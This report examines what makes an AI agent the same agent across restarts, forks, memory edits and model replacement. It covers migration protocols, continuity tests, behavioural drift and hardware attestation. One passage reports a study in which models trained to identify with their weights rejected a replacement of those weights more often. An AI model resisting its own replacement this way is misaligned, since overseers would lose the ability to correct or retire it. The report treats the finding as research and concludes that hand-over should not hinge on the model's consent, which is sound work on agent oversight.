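- Sole authorised continuation: the company has approved this instance, and no other, to carry on.

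Four cases show how a successor can be the same agent in one of these senses but not in another. In a restart, the program reloads its latest state. In a memory edit, the company removes the false inspection exemption that a supplier planted. In a model replacement, only the weights change. In a fork, the operator starts two copies from one saved state.

| Same... | Restart | Memory edit | Model replacement | Fork |
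|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both copies |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in both copies |
| Memory history | Yes | Only if the log keeps the old entry or an approved marker | Yes | Yes, up to the fork |
| Keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both copies |
| Behaviour | Yes, apart from random variation | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes, at first |
| Sole authorised continuation | Yes, if the old process has stopped | Yes, if the company approved the edit | Yes, if the company approved the model | At most one copy |

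At the moment of a fork, only authorisation can distinguish the two copies. But an authorised new model may still buy less carefully than the old one. A successor can also fail a test for the old agent's key after a sound hand-over, if it generates its own key.

Existing systems and laws define "the same agent" differently. Omega, described by Forough and colleagues, gives each agent an attested identity that commits to its whole software configuration, including the model, so a new model makes a new agent. The EU's AI Act requires providers to have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a test of sameness and proposes a more exact version. A system stays the same if it keeps its function, its list of commitments (such as accuracy and fairness) and the degree to which it meets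 them. An agent with a new model could pass Ferrario's test, and so could both copies of a forked agent.

Asking the agent does not settle the question, because its answer depends on its training. Hao and Ho (2026, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*) trained versions of five open-weight models to use "I" for different things, such as their weights or their running process. They then told each model, including the originals, that an identical deployment existed elsewhere. The original models identified that deployment as themselves in under 1% of responses. Versions trained to identify with their weights did so in 70% of responses, and versions trained to identify with their running process never did.

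Models trained to identify with their weights also rejected a proposal to replace those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, although the training text expressed no preferences. A hand-over should therefore not depend on the model's consent.

### The agent as identity record, memory and program

Zhao and Zhao define an agent by what has to persist when everything around it changes. In their design, an agent consists of three parts:

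- an identity record, which holds its name, values and relationships
- its memory, including unfinished work
- its body, meaning a particular version of its program with its prompts, tools and policies

The model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent are all replaceable, so the purchasing agent would remain the same agent after a change of model. A patched program would be a new revision in the same line, while a copy that someone else governs independently would be a new agent.

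In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also rejects the idea that a user talks to an abstract model or a piece of hardware, and instead ties the conversation partner to the memory of a conversation. Zhao and Zhao treat a chat as only a channel, and nothing said in it belongs to the agent until the program saves it.

Their division does not suit every agent. An adapter trained on the agent's records works with only one model, so replacing the model would discard part of the memory too.

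Zhao and Zhao set six conditions for a valid move:

1. The identity record and the agent's recorded ancestry stay the same unless someone with authority changes them.
2. The new memory extends or correctly converts the old one.
3. The program stays at the same version, unless a separately approved update changes it.
4. At most one cooperating instance may act for the agent.
5. Any ability that the agent gains or loses on the new host is visible, and nobody mistakes it for a change of identity.
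6. The names of machines, accounts and processes do not replace the agent's own name.

The last condition deals with a common confusion in which a new session finds the name of its program or chat account among its start-up files and gives that name when a user asks who it is.

The move itself has six phases:

1. Pause and fence. The source stops taking new work and raises the agent's authority number, which works like a fencing number.
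2. Checkpoint. The source records the versions of the identity, memory and program, along with unfinished tasks.
3. Validate. The target checks hashes, ancestry and its own abilities before it changes anything.
4. Bind. The target connects the agent to a model, accounts and credentials.
5. Reload. The target installs the saved state and opens new sessions.
6. Verify and resume. The target runs its checks, takes a new authority number, settles any action whose outcome is unclear and continues the old tasks.

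If the move fails, the source may resume only after a person has confirmed that no target is active. Zhao and Zhao therefore leave an operator to make the final decision about which machine continues. That operator may be the cloud provider, which the purchasing company does not trust.

### Five round trips

Zhao and Zhao first followed an agent already in use. It moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and later from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, program version and the numbers of 22 past tasks survived, but it had no unfinished work, so this case did not show whether unfinished work would survive too.

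A second study moved unfinished tasks between Codex and Muse, an AI service whose underlying model Zhao and Zhao could not identify. In each round trip, Codex added three numbers, saved the subtotal and paused. The agent then moved to Muse, which multiplied the subtotal and added a marker to the agent's memory. Finally, the agent moved back to a fresh Codex installation, where it had to recall the result and the markers from both Codex and Muse.

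After one qualifying run, all five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five controls that did the same arithmetic without moving. Zhao and Zhao also killed a Muse worker before it could reply. A second worker finished the task from the saved subtotal, and the system rejected a reply that carried the first worker's request number.

These trials show that the procedure can work, but not that it is reliable. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. A person had to operate Muse through its chat window. All the Muse cases shared one conversation, so Muse's correct answers about the agent's identity are weak evidence that the transferred memory worked.

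Zhao and Zhao do not claim that an agent behaves the same after a move. Their system also does not stop a malicious copy with working credentials, because the fourth condition binds only instances that follow the rules. The trials did not use hardware attestation. Zhao and Zhao recorded which model they requested from Codex, but had no independent proof of which model produced the output.

### Why inspecting the successor is not enough

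He and Yu check the change from one state to the next instead of judging the successor by itself. Their Cognitive Continuity Test examines the old state, the proposed new state and a file of evidence called a witness. The witness lists each change, who authorised it, what supports it and a receipt from the service that stored the new state. The test returns one of three verdicts:

- Valid: every required check passes.
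- Invalid: at least one check finds a contradiction, such as a signature from someone who lacks authority.
- Indeterminate: no check finds a contradiction, but some required evidence is missing.

The third verdict lets the company wait and try again when a server that holds a supporting document is down. Retrying should never lead the company to accept a forged receipt, so a contradiction always outweighs missing evidence.

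He and Yu also prove that no test of the successor's state alone can distinguish an authorised succession from an unauthorised one. In the purchasing example, let X be the agent's complete state. The proof goes as follows:

1. The company's policy includes an operation called "claim succession", which appoints a successor and leaves the state unchanged. Only the company may authorise it.
2. The company submits a claim *c*₊ that X should continue, with its own signature. The operator submits a claim *c*₋ for the same X, with the operator's signature. Both signatures are genuine, but only *c*₊ is authorised.
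3. A test T sees some observation O(X) of the successor's state. This could be a summary or every byte of X. Since both claims have the same X, T receives the same input, *y* = O(X), each time.
4. T may make random choices, but their probabilities depend only on *y*. Therefore Pr[T accepts *c*₊] = Pr[T accepts *c*₋].
5. If T never accepts the operator's claim, the probability on the right is zero. The probability on the left is then zero too, so T never accepts the company's claim.

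A test that accepts the company's successor 95% of the time must accept the operator's just as often. Returning "indeterminate" for both avoids a false approval but leaves the genuine successor unapproved. Even a secret key stored in X does not help, because both claims include it.

An interview has the same weakness. He and Yu keep the state and the method of answering fixed and change only the signature on the claim. A behavioural test that does not inspect that signature gives the same result as before, while the Cognitive Continuity Test returns "invalid".

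The simple proof shows that a test needs some information from outside the state, but not that this information must take the form of He and Yu's witness. The witness also does not stop every duplicate. If the operator copies X together with the company's signed witness, an offline verifier receives two identical sets of valid records. Rejecting the second copy still requires a current register or fencing numbers.

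Proof of ancestry is not enough either. Suppose an administrator may edit the agent's instructions, but the policy forbids anyone to remove the spending limit. If the administrator removes it and signs the change, the signature is genuine and the new state descends from the old one, but the test still returns "invalid" because the change breaks a fixed rule.

He and Yu compared their test with simpler checks on 576 synthetic cases. By design, 240 were valid, 240 were invalid and 96 lacked required evidence.

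| Check | Invalid cases admitted | Valid cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two states' text | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlap between old and new memories | 100% | 0% |
| Ancestry only | 80.0% | 0% |
| Cognitive Continuity Test | 0% | 0% |

The text check did poorly because changing one bank account number barely affects the overall text of a large state, while a legitimate clean-up of old notes may affect it a lot. The ancestry check's 80.0% admission rate for invalid cases is less informative, because it reflects how He and Yu composed their test set. The invalid cases came in ten equally common kinds, and the check rejected the two kinds it was relevant to and admitted the other eight.

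The same policy determined both the correct labels and the test's rules, so the perfect score in the last row shows that the software followed its specification. He and Yu did not compare the software with another system that had the same evidence and rules. They also did not move an agent between real models; their "model replacement" cases changed a model's name in a record without running any model.

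### Does a new model make a new agent?

Both designs allow the model to change. On another view, an agent's dispositions matter most: what it tends to choose, what it refuses and how it responds to pressure. The company trusted its purchasing agent partly because the agent had bought sensibly for months. If a reckless model inherits the records and the right to sign orders, the company may reasonably say it has a different agent.

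*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) describes a proposal by Beckmann and Butlin that partly supports this view. They hold that a change of model ends one candidate for the thing a user is talking to, even if the conversation continues. However, Loi distinguishes a recognisable character from the particular thing that has it. Listeners can recognise David Gilmour's guitar style in a solo by someone else. Likewise, dispositions can identify a type of agent without identifying a particular one. Thousands of customers may use the same model with much the same dispositions, but only one of the resulting agents is the company's.

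Whichever view is right, the company needs to know how much a new model changes the agent's decisions. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then asked it for a decision in one of 12 regulated fields and challenged that decision in the next message. The 5,760 runs included restarts of each model in a new session, to measure ordinary variation, and runs without the description and memories.

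| Model | Followed the rules under pressure | Change after a restart | Effect of the description and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| GLM | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |

Of the three models, only Gemma showed a statistically significant improvement with the files, at 5.8 points. Replacing Gemma with GLM would raise the rate of broken rules from 2.9% to 6.2%. Every model promised strong compliance in every run, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed this difference. Adding a note that the agent's values remained unchanged after an "infrastructure" update had no significant effect.

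Kang and colleagues found significant differences for two of the three pairs of models and concluded that identity survived the switch between GLM and DeepSeek. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the uncertainty range for that pair runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, which includes a difference as large as the one between Gemma and GLM. Two models can also have the same average while breaking different rules. The company would need about 620 independent test decisions from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 2.9% to 6.2%.

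A new model may also get less out of an unchanged memory. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, turn 48 invented histories into stored memories. Each model then answered questions from its own memories and from the other's. When the memories were free-form notes, inheriting them raised one model's accuracy by 9.91 percentage points and lowered the other's by 13.28. When they were facts in a fixed format, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

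Most errors with free-form notes came from facts the writer had left out. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. A Merkle proof would show that such notes arrived intact, but not that they were complete. In all 48 cases, repairing the notes without the original history failed to restore 90% of normal performance. With the history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The purchasing company should therefore keep the original emails and delivery notes as well as the agent's summaries.

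When Goyal and Ray changed the program that prepares memories for search by meaning, rebuilding the whole search index improved accuracy by 11.90 points. Rebuilding only half of it improved accuracy by 4.96 points and produced no error message. A successor should therefore finish rebuilding its index before it starts work.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent's self-description changed from careful to quick and decisive. The agent then accumulated memories under the new description. Restoring the original description did not restore the original behaviour, because the memories remained.

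### Measuring whether an agent is still itself

Behavioural tests of identity are still rough. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes five measures, including consistency and recovery. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, distinguish between recalling facts about an identity, expressing them in a self-description and acting on them. They combined 16 invented identities with three OpenAI model configurations and gave each of the 48 combinations 32 test questions or conversations.

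All 48 combinations named the agent's parent (the identity it descends from) when asked for it directly, but only one did when asked to describe itself, including where it came from. The agents may not have forgotten, since "where you come from" can mean many things. In a follow-up with eight identities, none of the descriptions initially included all three of the agent's name, its parent and how it addresses its collaborator. When the request listed the required facts, seven did.

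The choice of judge matters as well. Two AI models graded the same 768 answers and gave the same score to 48.3% of them. One judge's scores averaged 12.5 points lower than the other's. If the company used one judge before a hand-over and another afterwards, it could mistake the change of judge for a change in the agent. Zhao and Zhao did not test an agent before and after a real move.

An agent's self-description is a particularly poor guide to whether it is the same agent. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a model rebuilds its account of itself from whatever text is in its context. That account can stay the same while the instructions and memories that guide the agent change. Tests should therefore focus on decisions, such as whether the purchasing agent orders from a supplier that failed an inspection.

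Even a perfect match in decisions would not prove that the successor came from the predecessor. Both copies in a fork pass the same tests, and an impostor can learn to pass them. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a contest in this kind of impersonation. One model questions a fresh instance of another for as long as it likes, then tries to convince a judge that it is the same type of model as the one it questioned.

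Proof of descent does not show that a successor behaves as well as its predecessor. The company can sign every change and keep every record, and the new model may still break twice as many rules as the old one. The company therefore needs evidence of descent to decide which successor is eligible for the old agent's authority, and evidence of behaviour to decide whether to grant it.

### Adding hardware attestation

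Neither Zhao and Zhao's system nor the Cognitive Continuity Test, as published, uses hardware attestation. Both rely on trusted machines or services to report honestly. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives a small example of how to connect hardware attestation to an agent, by including a digest that stands for the agent's model in the attested state. In an experiment, altering that digest led the verifier to mark the evidence as contested instead of accepting it. But the experiment used a software imitation of a security chip, invented evidence, and a labelled value in place of a hash of real weights.

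For the purchasing agent, a full combination might work like this:

1. The predecessor and successor complete the attestation handshake. The predecessor then pauses and sends the memory, but not the signing key.
2. The predecessor adds hashes of the identity record, program, instructions and model to its hand-over statement, which its quote covers.
3. The company signs a list of permitted changes, such as replacing one model with another.
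4. The successor hashes everything it has loaded and obtains a quote that covers those hashes and its public key.
5. The company's server checks both quotes and compares the differences with the permitted changes. An invalid result cancels the move, while an indeterminate one keeps the predecessor paused.
6. The successor makes a set of test decisions with simulated suppliers and a simulated bank. The server signs the results together with the hashes from step 4, so nobody can reuse them for a different model or memory.
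7. The server retires the predecessor, registers the successor as the current instance with a new fencing number, and only then authorises its signing key.

If the company withholds the right to sign until the end, it can cancel after a bad test. The predecessor can then resume, because the successor has never been able to place an order. The successor will have read the memory, though, so the handshake has to come first.

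Step 7 is the hardest to build. He and Yu say that a deployment must recheck the current state and authority at this point and switch to the successor in a single operation that cannot stop halfway. They specify that operation but have not implemented it. Their proof that a "valid" verdict is sound also assumes that each check is correct. Attestation can show which checking program ran, but not that it gave the right result on whether an email supports a change to a supplier's record.

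The successor cannot hash the model's weights if an outside provider runs the model. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a method that uses a model's internal calculations to show that a particular model produced a particular output, but it would need the provider's cooperation. Without such evidence, the results from step 6 apply only until the provider changes the model, so the company would have to keep repeating the test decisions while the agent works.
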